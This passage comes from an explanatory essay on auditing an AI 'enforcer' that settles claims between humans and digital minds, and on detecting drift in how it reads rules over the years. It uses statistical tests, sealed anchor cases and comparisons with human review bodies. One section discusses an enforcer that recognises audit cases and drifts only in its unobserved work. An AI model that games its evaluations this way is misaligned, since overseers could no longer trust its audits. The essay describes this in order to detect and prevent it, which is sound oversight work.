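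McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. It ignores the 352 cases that didn't change and assumes that each of the others was equally likely to move either way:

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 20² ÷ 48 = 8.33

Chance would produce a value at least this large about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004). For the same-year repeat, the value is 0. NCES's *t statistics* describes a similar calculation used by NAEP. It divides the average change in marks by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. For the 400 anchor cases, the result is 2.9, almost exactly the square root of McNemar's figure. The standard error also gives a 95 per cent margin around the net drift, from about 1.6 to 8.4 points. The auditors can therefore be fairly sure that the enforcer has become more generous, but much less sure by how much.

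The test also assumes that the cases change independently. If thirty anchor cases are nearly identical claims about a one-year pause, a single change in how the enforcer treats such pauses could reverse all thirty decisions, and the test would count that one change as thirty pieces of evidence. The auditors could avoid this by treating each group of similar cases as a single unit.

Net drift can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the enforcer grants 20 more claims by digital minds than it did at the founding and 20 fewer by humans. Net drift is zero, even though the enforcer has become more favourable to digital minds and less favourable to humans. The auditors should therefore report a separate figure for each kind of claimant and each kind of dispute. They should choose these groups beforehand, because testing twenty groups with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in each would produce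 about one false alarm on average.

A set weighted towards borderline cases also overstates the effect on ordinary claimants. Suppose 300 of the 400 anchor cases are borderline and all the drift occurred among them. The drift is then 20 cases in 300, or 6.7 points. If only a tenth of real claims are borderline, the share of all claims that the enforcer grants has risen by about 0.7 points. If a report gave only the 6.7 points, which measure how much the reading has changed, or only the 0.7 points, which measure how many people it affects, one side could more easily exaggerate the change or the other dismiss it.

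### How many anchor cases the auditors need

The number of cases depends on the smallest net drift the auditors want to detect (*d*) and on the gross change they expect (*g*), both written as fractions:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × *g* ÷ *d*²

The constant 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drift and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If 7 per cent of cases change and the auditors want to detect a net drift of 2 points, they need 7.84 × 0.07 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,370 cases. To detect a drift of 1 point, they need four times as many, about 5,500. With 400 cases, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drift of 3.7 points and would probably miss one below about 2.6 points.

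Repeating decisions reduces the number of cases needed. If the auditors average ten decisions on each case in both years, the noise falls as much as it would with ten times as many cases, so 400 cases are enough to detect a drift of about 1.2 points. Human markers could hardly re-mark every paper ten times, but an AI system needs only more computing time to repeat its decisions.

However, repeats make the result more precise only for the cases in the set. If the enforcer has become stricter about merged minds and the set contains no merged minds, no number of repeats will reveal it. With a fixed budget, auditors should usually add different cases before they add repeats.

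### Catching slow drift with a running total

English schools provide an example of slow drift. *A review of standards in GCSE computer science* concludes that the standard for this qualification, which pupils take at about sixteen, probably became slightly more severe between 2014 and 2019. This happened through a series of small changes, and senior examiners probably could not have detected the change in any single year.

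A cumulative-sum chart catches this kind of drift by adding up small deviations. Suppose the auditors slip 100 anchor cases into the enforcer's work each month. From the founding record they know how many grants to expect. They subtract that number from the actual number of grants, and call the result *x*. They also choose an allowance, *k*, to keep ordinary noise from building up, and keep a running total that never falls below zero:

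new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *x* − *k*)

Auditors usually set the allowance, *k*, at half the change they want to detect. To detect a shift of 2 points, they would set *k* at 1 grant a month. In this example, they raise an alarm when the total reaches 8.

| Month | Grants above the expected number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
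| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | −1 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 |

No single month looks alarming, but the total passes 8 in the eighth month. A second total, calculated with the sign of *x* reversed, would detect drift towards refusal.

If noise is as large as in the earlier example, these two totals would raise a false alarm roughly once in 24 years and detect a lasting 2-point shift after about eight months on average. Auditors who looked at each month separately could make false alarms equally rare by raising an alarm only when a month deviated by at least about 5.5 grants, but they would then take about two and a half years on average to detect the same shift.

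An error in the founding record can cause a false alarm, because it recurs in every monthly comparison. If the founding enforcer happened to refuse more claims than usual during the recording, every later month will seem slightly generous, and the total will climb even though nothing has changed. This is another reason to record a hundred founding decisions on each case.

How easily the alarm should go off depends on what happens when it does. NCES has markers stop whenever the result of its calculation is below −1.5 or above 1.5, even though about 15 per cent of acceptable results fall outside that range. For the markers, a false alarm leads only to a discussion or some retraining. An enforcer audited monthly under the same rule would have about two false alarms a year, which would be intolerable if each one suspended payments.

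### When the enforcer recognises the test

As with the founding examples, the enforcer might learn the answers to anchor cases while drifting in its other work. This could happen without any intent to deceive if developers accidentally included old audit files in its training data, because the enforcer would then reproduce the recorded outcomes from memory.

The founders could guard against this by randomly dividing the anchor cases into an open set and a sealed set. Auditors would reuse the open set every year and take an unused batch from the sealed set for each audit. If the open cases show no drift and the sealed ones show 6 points of drift, the enforcer has probably learned the open cases.

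The sealed set would have to be large, because forty annual audits of 1,370 cases each would use up 54,800 cases. The founding enforcer could decide that many quickly, but people would have to check that the files made sense and keep them secret for decades. If the whole sealed set leaked, the open and sealed cases would again give the same result, and the auditors might be reassured by that.

Auditors can make files harder to recognise by changing the names, the wording and the order of the facts. This prevents the enforcer from matching a file word for word, but a capable system might still recognise an unusual combination of facts. New wording may also change an outcome by itself, so the founders should prepare several versions of each case and record the founding enforcer's decisions on all of them.

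### When the world or the disputes have changed

An old case can test something different when it is decided again. McClellan mentions that an answer on whether Pluto is a planet can change from correct to incorrect when scientists revise their definitions. Experts then have to decide whether the question can still be used to compare results over time. Sometimes no comparison is possible. NCES does not compare results across years for its 2011 writing test, because pupils took it on computers for the first time.

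The auditors could give the enforcer two versions of each anchor case. One describes the founding world, including the forty copies that existed then, and asks for a decision as of that date. The other gives the same facts about the claimant but lets the enforcer rely on what it knows about the present. If the enforcer still grants a full share in the first version but grants half a share in the second, when there are forty billion copies, the number of copies explains the change. If it now grants half a share in both, its interpretation has changed.

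This comparison separates the two causes, but humans and copies could still disagree about whether a larger population should reduce anyone's share. It also makes a blind test harder, because only the version set in the present can pass as an ordinary claim, while the enforcer could easily tell from the date that a claim from the founding year was part of an audit.

Before updating a file that describes an obsolete storage device, the auditors should have the enforcer decide the old and new versions many times each in the same year, and accept the new version only if the grant rates match. A match shows only that the present enforcer treats the two versions alike. If the enforcer no longer gives weight to some detail of the old device, the rates can match even though the new file omits that detail, so the auditors should keep the original file and retest it occasionally.

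The founding anchor cases don't cover new kinds of dispute. If minds begin to merge in the settlement's twentieth year, the auditors can add cases about merging and record the enforcer's first decisions on them, but those cases can only reveal drift after year 20. If the enforcer's general idea of continuation had already shifted, the shift would be part of the new baseline. A preserved copy of the founding enforcer could supply an older baseline by deciding the new cases itself, but it would first need a briefing on merging, which might influence its decisions. The auditors should report the results for each generation of cases separately, so that newer cases with little measured drift don't hide the drift in the founding ones.

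### Separating the effect of precedents from the effect of the model

Decisions in some anchor cases ought to change because later rulings have settled questions that were open at the founding. Suppose the founding enforcer granted a copy's claim in 40 of 100 decisions. In year 8, a binding ruling establishes that shared memories matter more than having begun as a copy. The enforcer now grants the claim in 98 of 100 decisions because it is following precedent, as its designers intended.

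The auditors could use the reason model to find every changed case that a binding ruling now settles. Suppose such rulings explain 22 of the 34 cases that moved to grant. Removing those 22 from the audit would be a mistake, because drift can also happen through binding rulings. In the chain that extended a 30-day pause to seven years, each grant bound the enforcer in later cases. If the auditors excused every change that a precedent required, they would miss the whole chain.

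A better method is to measure the effect of precedents separately from the effect of model changes. The auditors test the founding model and the current model, each with the founding case base and then with the current case base. All four combinations decide the same anchor cases, with the same instructions and search program. The invented results below match a net drift of 5 points.

| Model | Share granted with founding case base | Share granted with current case base |
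|---|---|---|
| Founding model | 50% | 53% |
| Current model | 51% | 55% |

Replacing the founding case base with the current one adds 3 points when the founding model decides and 4 when the current model does, or 3.5 on average. Replacing the model adds 1 point with the founding case base and 2 with the current one, or 1.5 on average. The two averages sum to the 5 points of drift. Most of the drift in this example comes through the precedents, so restoring the founding model but still requiring it to follow the current rulings would remove only 2 points.

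The new rulings raise the current model's grants by 4 points and the founding model's by 3, so the current model seems to respond slightly more to them. That difference could easily be noise, because its standard error would be about 0.6 points even with 400 cases and ten decisions on each in every combination.

The comparison works only if the founding model still runs, and companies retire models, as Suttle and Lillis found during their own experiments. It also works only if the current model has not trained on the later rulings. Otherwise those rulings will influence its decisions even when the auditors supply only the founding case base, and some of the precedents' effect will appear to come from the model. Training every new model on the founding examples alone would avoid this. The founding model may also misinterpret rulings about technology that did not exist when it was trained.

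The four results show where the drift is now, but it may have begun elsewhere. Suppose a model update in year 10 made the enforcer more generous, and it issued hundreds of generous rulings before the developers reversed the update in year 12. An audit in year 20 would attribute nearly all the drift to precedents, although the faulty update caused it. The auditors could delete rulings from a copy of the case base, one at a time or in related groups, and see which deletions bring the anchor cases back towards their founding outcomes. They could then have the founding model decide the claims behind those rulings, using only the precedents that existed at the time. If it refuses claims that the enforcer granted in year 11, the enforcer's model had probably changed first, and the precedents preserved the change after the reversal.

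## Measuring drift from the record of rulings

Auditors need access to the enforcer to have it re-decide anchor cases. A journalist, a historian or a party that distrusts the auditors may have only the public record, which gives the factors, reason and outcome of each ruling. They can't get a second ruling on the same claim, so they have to infer changes in the rule from rulings on different claims.

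### Why the grant rate misleads

The share of claims that the enforcer grants, the most obvious figure to follow, depends on which claims people bring as well as on how the enforcer reads the rule. Suppose that in the first year half the claims are clear cases, of which 90 per cent succeed, and half are borderline, of which 30 per cent succeed. The table compares that year with two possible later years.

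| Year | Clear claims | Borderline claims | Clear claims granted | Borderline claims granted | All claims granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Later year, more clear claims | 70% | 30% | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Later year, more borderline claims | 30% | 70% | 90% | 47% | 60% |

In the first of the later years, the overall rate has risen by 12 points without any drift. In the second, the overall rate is unchanged, even though the enforcer now grants borderline claims 50% more often than it used to.

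An outsider can correct for this by applying each later year's rates to the first year's mix. The year with more clear claims then comes out at 60 per cent, as it should, and the year with more borderline claims at 68.5 per cent. But somebody has to sort the claims by the same standard every year, using the recorded factors and not the enforcer's description of a claim as borderline. The correction also misses changes within a category. If borderline claims used to involve pauses of about 60 days and now involve pauses of about 300, the enforcer may grant fewer of them without having become stricter.

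### Disputes that never reach the enforcer

A subtler problem is that the parties decide which disputes get a ruling. George Priest and Benjamin Klein analysed this in 1984, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, reviews their argument and later research on it.

In the model, every dispute is a point on a line, and the claimant wins if the point lies at or beyond the legal standard. Both parties know the standard, but each estimates the position of their dispute with some error. They go to court if

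*P*c − *P*d > (*C* − *S*) ÷ *J*

Here *P*c and *P*d are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the probability that the claimant will win. *C* is their combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of a compromise, and *J* is the sum at stake.

The same error in judging the facts matters much more near the standard than far from it. If the claimant thinks the dispute lies exactly on the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, they put the claimant's chances at 50 and 16 per cent, a gap of 34 points. If both place it two standard deviations lower still, the chances are 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, a gap of about 2 points. The parties therefore tend to settle clear cases and litigate close ones. As their estimates become more accurate, the disputes that reach court cluster around the standard, with about half on each side, so claimants win about half of them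 wherever the standard lies.

Under these conditions, an enforcer's limit on pauses could move a long way without changing the success rate. If the limit is 100 days, minds and the payment office might contest pauses of 80 to 120 days, and half the claimants would win. If the limit later reaches 400 days and everyone knows it, the office would pay for a 100-day pause without argument. The contested pauses would then last 320 to 480 days, and half the claimants would still win.

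Klerman and Lee think Priest and Klein went too far in concluding that nobody could infer a change in the law from success rates. Priest and Klein saw that only about 1 per cent of American cases went to trial and assumed that the other 99 per cent settled, but judges dispose of many cases without a trial. A better estimate is that about two thirds of American cases settle, and in other countries often a fifth or fewer. *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, an earlier article by Klerman and Lee, argues that selection is therefore only partial, and that it weakens the effect of a legal change on the success rate without removing it.

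The evidence that selection happens is good. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed medical malpractice files and found that 10 per cent of claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of claims without one. The evidence that selection makes success rates uninformative is much weaker. Another study started from the idea that people bring weaker employment discrimination claims during recessions, when new jobs are hard to find. Priest and Klein's theory predicts that the success rate would stay the same, but it fell.

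The strength of selection under a settlement would depend on the procedure. If the enforcer ruled on every payment, contested or not, the parties would have nothing to select. If it ruled only on contested claims, its published reasons would help both sides predict the outcome, and an outsider could learn less from the success rate. A change in who brings claims might also raise the rate. Priest and Klein predicted that the side with more at stake would win more of the cases that reach court, and an organisation that funds a test claim for a million copies has much more at stake than a single copy. Klerman and Lee report only weak evidence for this prediction.

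### Finding where the boundary lies

The facts of the contested claims reveal what the success rate conceals. In the pause example, the outsider can see that people have stopped arguing about 100 days and started arguing about 400. A more exact method is to estimate, for each period, the pause length at which half of claims succeed. The outsider fits a curve to the record:

probability of a grant = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *L*)ᵇ)

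Here *t* is the length of the pause, *L* is the boundary, and *b* measures how sharply the chance of success falls as pauses lengthen. These are invented results for two five-year periods.

| Length of pause | Granted in years 1–5 | Granted in years 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50 days | 36 of 40 | No claims |
| 50–100 days | 56 of 80 | 36 of 40 |
| 100–200 days | 24 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| 200–400 days | 4 of 40 | 24 of 80 |
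| 400–800 days | No claims | 4 of 40 |
| All | 120 of 240 | 120 of 240 |

The enforcer granted exactly half the claims in both periods, but the boundary moved from 100 days to 200. With this many claims, the 95 per cent interval is about 87 to 115 days for the first estimate and 174 to 229 for the second, so chance is very unlikely to explain the move.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a boundary even without the facts of each case. Joel Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995) uses Priest and Klein's model and the trial and success rates of individual judges to estimate the legal standard, how unequal the stakes were, and how uncertain the parties were. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the model. If an enforcer recorded the facts of each case in a fixed form, most of the model's assumptions would be unnecessary.

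The boundary can appear to move because some other fact has changed. This could happen if hardly any paused minds had a maintained backup in the first period and nearly all did in the second, even if the enforcer gave backups the same weight in both. The outsider should compare only minds with backups across the two periods, or include every recorded factor in the curve and calculate the boundary for one fixed type of claimant. Each recorded factor must also mean the same thing throughout. A pause of 200 days means the same thing in any year, but if the enforcer has loosened its test for shared memory and the public record shows only that the factor was present, no curve will reveal the change.

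### Counting rulings that contradict each other

Some disputes have no natural scale like the length of a pause. For these, an outsider can look for pairs of rulings that violate the result model, which requires a claim to succeed if it is at least as strong as one that succeeded before. Di Florio and colleagues give an example from trade secrets law. In the first case, a company had taken security measures, but people could discover the secret by taking its product apart, and the company had told outsiders about the secret. The company won. In the second case, the company had taken the same measures and its product could also be taken apart, but the defendant had deceived it and nobody had told outsiders. The second company lost, although its case was stronger.

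The total number of contradictory pairs is a poor measure of drift. It grows roughly with the square of the number of rulings, so a record twice as long will contain about four times as many contradictions even if nothing has changed. Dividing by the number of pairs that could have contradicted each other corrects for this, but it doesn't solve the worse problem that noise also produces contradictions.

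The direction of the contradictions is more useful. Suppose the enforcer granted a share *p* of identical claims in an early period and a share *q* in a late one. If each early ruling is paired with each late ruling, a late grant contradicts an early refusal in (1 − *p*)*q* of the pairs, and a late refusal contradicts an early grant in *p*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second share from the first gives *q* − *p*, the change in the grant rate.

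| Early grant rate | Late grant rate | Pairs that became more generous | Pairs that became stricter | All contradictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 24% | 24% | 48% | 0 points |
| 60% | 70% | 28% | 18% | 46% | 10 points |

In the second row, the enforcer has drifted by 10 points but contradicts itself slightly less often than before, so anyone who followed only the total would think it had improved. The formula is exact only for identical claims, but the direction is still informative for claims that differ.

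One bizarre ruling can inflate the count. If the enforcer once refused an overwhelmingly strong claim, that contradicts hundreds of grants, and the outsider should treat all those pairs as a single piece of evidence. Comparable pairs also become rarer as the list of factors grows. If each factor appears in half of all claims, independently of the others, the chance that one randomly chosen claim is at least as strong as another is about 5.6 per cent with ten factors and about 0.3 per cent with twenty.

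The most serious gap is that an enforcer can drift without contradicting itself. In the chain that took the accepted pause from 30 days to seven years, each grant concerned a longer pause than any the enforcer had ruled on, so it contradicted no earlier refusal. An enforcer can also avoid contradictions indefinitely by carefully distinguishing new cases from old ones. An enforcer with a low count has been consistent with its past rulings, but it may still have moved a long way from the first of them.

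### How often the enforcer distinguishes its precedents

Distinguishing a precedent leaves no contradiction in the record, so an outsider should track it separately. For each important precedent, the outsider counts the later rulings that follow it and those that distinguish it, and notes the ground each time. Suppose that in the first five years the enforcer considered the founding precedent, a refusal after a 400-day pause, in 50 rulings and distinguished it in 5. In years 16 to 20 it considered the precedent in 60 rulings and distinguished it in 42, citing the claimant's backup as the ground in 36. The precedent is still formally binding, but it now rarely affects claimants who have a backup.

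Auditors can usefully compare how often the enforcer distinguishes precedents that favour claimants with how often it distinguishes those that go against them. If it distinguished about 10 per cent of binding grants in both periods, but the rate for binding refusals rose from 10 to 70 per cent, it has probably become more generous. If both rates rose, the reason might only be that new technology had made old rulings of every kind less relevant.

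Distinguishing is also a legitimate part of deciding cases, so a high rate doesn't prove drift unless the outsider examines the grounds. If most paused minds acquired backups between the two periods, the enforcer would have had more occasions to use that ground even if it had always regarded backups as decisive. The outsider can check whether the few early claimants with backups won, and whether the enforcer applies the ground consistently. If it says that a backup is decisive for a digital mind but gives no weight to one kept for a human's memory device, the ground looks like an excuse.

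The rate can also be too low, because an enforcer doesn't have to distinguish an awkward precedent if it never mentions it or its search program fails to find it. The outsider should therefore use the recorded factors to work out which precedents applied to each claim, and count the ones that the ruling left out. Following a precedent can also change the rule, as happened in the chain of pauses, so a fall in the rate of distinguishing doesn't prove that the rule is stable.

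### Changes in how the reasons use key words

The wording of the reasons may change before the outcomes do. The legal scholar Jack Balkin coined the phrase "ideological drift" in 1990 for the way ideas change political significance when people keep reintroducing them in new contexts. The significance of a word like "continuing" could change in a similar way even while the word appears in every ruling.

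The simplest method is to collect the sentences that explain the word and count which other words appear in them. In the first five years, 60 per cent of rulings on pauses might discuss whether the mind was *running*, and 20 per cent whether its *stored state* was intact. By years 16 to 20, the figures might be 15 and 75 per cent. This would suggest that the enforcer once thought of continuing as an activity and now thinks of it as the survival of a record. Someone who noticed the change early could look for claims where the two ideas would lead to different rulings, such as those about a mind that nobody intends to restart, and check how the enforcer ruled.

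Word counts are the easiest of these figures to produce and to misread. A new model may prefer different words for the same idea, and a run of disputes about damaged storage would increase mentions of stored state in the reasons, however the enforcer interpreted the rules. Comparing only rulings with the same recorded factors removes some of this effect. Interpretation can also drift without a change in vocabulary, as when the US Supreme Court claimed "substantial consistency" while changing the law on car searches. The counts are best used to choose which rulings to read in full.

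### Scoring judges by their votes

Political scientists have spent decades trying to measure whether judges change. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, developed the best-known method. It places each US Supreme Court justice on a line from liberal to conservative, and the justice's place on it is called an ideal point. A justice votes to reverse the lower court's decision if

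*α* + *βθ* + *ε* > 0

*θ* is the justice's ideal point in that year's term, *α* and *β* describe the case, and *ε* stands for chance. Martin and Quinn assume that *θ* changes by a random step from one term to the next, so justices can move, but large jumps between terms are unlikely. They fitted the model to the votes of 29 justices in 3,450 cases between 1953 and 1999 and found that many of the justices' ideal points had shifted over time.

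Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, applied the method to the terms from 1937 to 2005. Of the 26 justices who served at least ten terms, 12 drifted to the left, 7 to the right and 3 in both directions at different times, while 4 showed no drift. The usual assumption had been that mature lawyers with settled views don't change and that the Court changes only when its membership does.

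The best-known example is Justice Harry Blackmun. He dissented in 1972 when the Court struck down existing death penalty laws, but in 1994 he announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". He maintained that the Court had moved and he hadn't. An enforcer accused of drift could similarly claim that the world had changed and it hadn't. One justice's drift can also change the law. Epstein and colleagues calculate that if Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had kept her original views, she probably wouldn't have cast the deciding vote in 2003 to uphold a law school's use of race in admissions.

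A shift in a judge's rulings can be temporary. Ho and Quinn (2009), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, studied Justice Owen Roberts, whose votes turned in favour of President Franklin Roosevelt's policies at about the time Roosevelt threatened to add members to the Supreme Court. They found a sharp shift to the left in the 1936 term that appears to have been sudden and temporary. An outsider who compared only 1935 with 1936 would have reported drift, but a longer series shows a temporary change, possibly in response to political pressure.

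A judge's early years may also be a poor baseline. *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences about Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Quinn and colleagues, 2008) describes a disagreement over whether justices vote differently when they are new. One researcher found that most were unstable in their first year, another team found such effects in roughly half, and a third study found no general pattern. For an AI enforcer, it would be safer to use several early years as the baseline and check whether the first stands out.

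An overall score can hide what happened to a particular rule. In *New Measurement Technologies*, Ho and Morse (2017) examined the votes of Justice Robert Jackson, who left the Court for a year to prosecute Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. His votes moved to the right after he returned, but the average may hide a larger shift on economic regulation, though the data were too poor to confirm this. A single score for an enforcer would also combine rulings on pauses with rulings on copies.

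### Why the scores need links between periods

If every justice votes for the liberal side more often this year than last, the votes alone can't show whether the justices have all become more liberal or the liberal side has had stronger cases. An older method, which Martin and Quinn discuss, attributes the median change in the justices' scores from one term to the next to the cases and subtracts it from every score. A study that used this correction found that 9 of 16 justices had changed, but Martin and Quinn object that nobody can know whether the correction is the right size.

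Epstein and colleagues use a method that relies on justices whose service overlaps. Earl Warren never sat with Antonin Scalia, but William Brennan sat with both, so his votes make it possible to compare them. As Epstein and colleagues explain, the method still can't determine whether all the justices moved together. If the voting records are consistent with every justice having moved equally in one direction, it attributes the change to the cases.

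This makes the method useless for a lone enforcer, because any shift in its rulings is a shift by the whole court. Martin and Quinn also discard unanimous decisions, since these decisions don't show how justices differ, and a court with one member is always unanimous. Adding exact copies of the enforcer wouldn't help, because any disagreements between them would be only noise. Ho and Morse point out more generally that the scores summarise differences between the judges of one court.

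Michael Bailey, a political scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the scores are unreliable over time even for the Supreme Court. They show the Court reaching a conservative peak in the early 1970s, when it was establishing a right to abortion and striking down the death penalty. Bailey (2021) argues in *Bridge Ideal Points* that the Court had moved to the right but was still fairly liberal. The scores miss this, he argues, because Martin and Quinn assume that every year's cases come from the same distribution, and the cases had changed. In a guest post for the *Washington Monthly*, he says that Quinn, writing with Daniel Ho, has also expressed concern about using the scores to compare preferences over time.

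Bailey's alternative, which he first set out in detail in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions* (2007), is to add observations that connect one period or institution with another. For example, a justice may comment on a decision from before their time. The Monkey Cage's *The Ideologies of Supreme Court Justices and Presidents* (2010) cites Clarence Thomas, who joined the Court in 1991 and said that it had wrongly decided the 1973 abortion case *Roe v. Wade*. The 2021 data include 2,380 positions that justices took on earlier cases, 681 that presidents took on Supreme Court cases, and 360 cases that Bailey could rank as more or less conservative than another case. His scores often support the same conclusions as Martin and Quinn's, so the links matter most when the caseload has changed.

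An enforcer's record would already contain some of these links. The recorded factors show that some claims are stronger than others, much like Bailey's ranked cases, and the enforcer may say in its reasons that an old ruling was mistaken. But its silence about other rulings would be hard to interpret. An enforcer that reads an old ruling through its present idea of "continuing" may sincerely agree with a decision it would no longer make.

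Measuring drift would therefore require a second judge. A panel of humans and digital minds could decide a sample of each year's claims from the sealed facts, without seeing the enforcer's rulings, and publish its votes. Replacing only a few members at a time would preserve the kind of overlap that connects Warren with Scalia. Suppose the enforcer granted 60 per cent of the sample in the first year and the panel 58 per cent, and twenty years later they granted 72 and 61 per cent. The gap would have grown from 2 points to 11. Because both judged the same claims, a change in the mix of claims probably wouldn't explain most of that increase. But the panel can drift too. If both had become ten points more generous, the gap would still be 2 points, and an outsider could detect the change only from cases whose outcomes at the founding somebody had recorded.

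## Organising audits and correcting the drift they find

A record of founding outcomes is useful only if someone is allowed to test the enforcer against it and someone has the power to act on the result. Human institutions have often provided only one of these. Some reviewers could point out errors but not correct them, and others had good reasons not to look closely.

### Who should audit the enforcer

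Besides the published rulings, auditors need the sealed anchor cases and the full facts behind the public summaries. They also need to run the enforcer with the instructions and precedents it uses for real claims, changing one input at a time. They should pick the copies they test at random from those in use, because if the enforcer's operator supplied a special copy for testing, the working copies could drift unnoticed.

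A sensible timetable would be a small test every month, a large one every year and another before any software update. Monthly tests will sometimes raise false alarms, so an alarm shouldn't stop payments, but it could stop new rulings on the disputed question from becoming binding until somebody has investigated. In the chain of pause cases, that would keep the limit where it was without taking a share from anyone.

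A human panel could do much of the work. If the yearly audit uses 1,370 anchor cases and each member needs half an hour to read one, every member would spend about four months on it full-time. That workload is manageable, but digital minds would have reason to distrust a panel made up entirely of humans, who are the other party to the bargain. Human readings of a word like "continuing" can shift over the decades too.

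AI auditors are faster, but an auditor built from the enforcer's own model may share its drift. Suppose the enforcer wrongly grants 10 per cent of the claims in a sample, and an auditor also misjudges one claim in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the auditor misses about a tenth of the wrong grants, so about 1 per cent of the sample is both wrong and undetected. An exact copy of the enforcer makes nearly all the same mistakes, so it misses almost the whole 10 per cent and the audit finds almost no errors.

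Using an auditor from a different developer helps, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so the two systems may still make the same mistakes. The parties can test for this with sealed founding examples. If the enforcer and the auditor each get 100 out of 1,000 wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, they should have about 10 mistakes in common. If they have 60 in common, the auditor's agreement with the enforcer is weak evidence that a ruling is right. Shared training matters much less for mechanical work, such as counting how many anchor cases have changed outcome.

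The parties could also appoint their own auditors in equal numbers, since digital minds could otherwise win a majority by copying themselves. Each team would hold its own sealed cases, so a leak from one wouldn't spoil the other's. Each would look hardest for drift that favours the other side. It would be better to let either team start an investigation but require both to approve a correction. If both had to agree before an investigation could start, the side that gained from a change could block it.

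### Veterans' appeals that passed review

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans whom the government has refused benefits, mostly for disability. For years it chose a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions and had staff lawyers check them for legal errors and write to the judge suggesting a correction when they found one. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the random selection as a natural experiment, comparing reviewed decisions with the rest in data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed, or on how often the court above the Board sent a case back for a new decision.

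Meanwhile the Board was reporting that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning one sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. The court reversed or sent back about three quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error. Veterans probably appeal the weakest decisions, so the share of all passed decisions that were wrong may be lower. But that selection can't explain why the reviewers and the court differed so much about the same decisions.

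Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review was probably ineffective by design. The Board also used the lawyers' findings to measure its own performance, so every error they recorded lowered its score. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* adds that such scores affect an agency's funding. David Ames, a co-author who once ran the review office, said its talented lawyers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

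The definition of an error also mattered. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) testified to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, that reviewers looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable". They could report an error only if most of the reviewing lawyers and their chief agreed. Judges could ignore the report, and the Board didn't check whether they had corrected anything. In the 2022 financial year, the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the newer appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. Over four years, the court sent back all or part of more than 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed.

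In the Board's defence, about three quarters of the court's recorded reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations, and the court rarely reversed the outcome outright. Curda reports the Board's view that no statute defines an adequate explanation, which gives the court broad freedom to find fault. But an inadequate explanation is a serious fault in an enforcer whose reasons bind later panels, even if the claimant got the right payment.

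A review limited to indisputable errors would be almost useless against interpretive drift. When the enforcer extends the accepted pause from 300 days to 375, reasonable people can disagree about whether it was right, and the same is true of each later extension. Reviewers could therefore approve every ruling and report 100 per cent accuracy while the limit grew to seven years.

To catch the chain, they would have to compare rulings with each other, which the Board has resisted. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) criticised the Department of Veterans Affairs for not assessing whether its adjudicators decided consistently. More than twenty years later, GAO recommended that the Board study how to assess this, and the Board refused. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a page that follows up the recommendations, the Board argued that judges should be independent and that some variation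 is proper because cases differ. GAO replied that a study would look for systematic inconsistencies without forcing any judge to change a decision. The disagreement was unresolved in 2025, although by then the Board required judges to say within ten days whether they would correct a reported error.

Independence is a weaker excuse for an enforcer, because its copies have no separate consciences to protect. The Board was right, though, to choose decisions at random. An enforcer's designers could do the same, and in the first year they could send the enforcer only some of the auditors' findings to see whether the findings changed anything.

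### The reach of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta announced the Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Special Collection of the Case Law on Freedom of Expression* (2022) explains that the Board decides which requests to review, can ask Meta for information and must publish its reasons. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post, but only has to respond publicly to its recommendations about wider policy.

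The Board's rulings set narrow precedents. Its charter, as quoted by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, makes earlier decisions "highly persuasive" for the Board itself when the facts are substantially similar. In *Oversight Board cases*, Meta promises to apply a decision beyond the disputed post only to "identical content with parallel context", and only when that is technically and operationally possible. This binds fewer cases than even the result model of precedent, which also covers stronger claims. In the earlier comparison with ten factors, a ruling under the result model settled 16 combinations of facts, whereas a ruling that covered only identical claims would settle one.

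Darmon and Reed judge the Board largely a failure. It issued fewer than 250 cases in five years, during which Meta made hundreds of billions of decisions about content. They blame part-time members, power disputes among its trustees, members and administrators, and its position outside the company, which let Meta reject its recommendations at will. The last criticism is fair about policy but overlooks the Board's rulings on posts, which are binding. Platformer's *Oversight Board* reports that few people are satisfied with the result.

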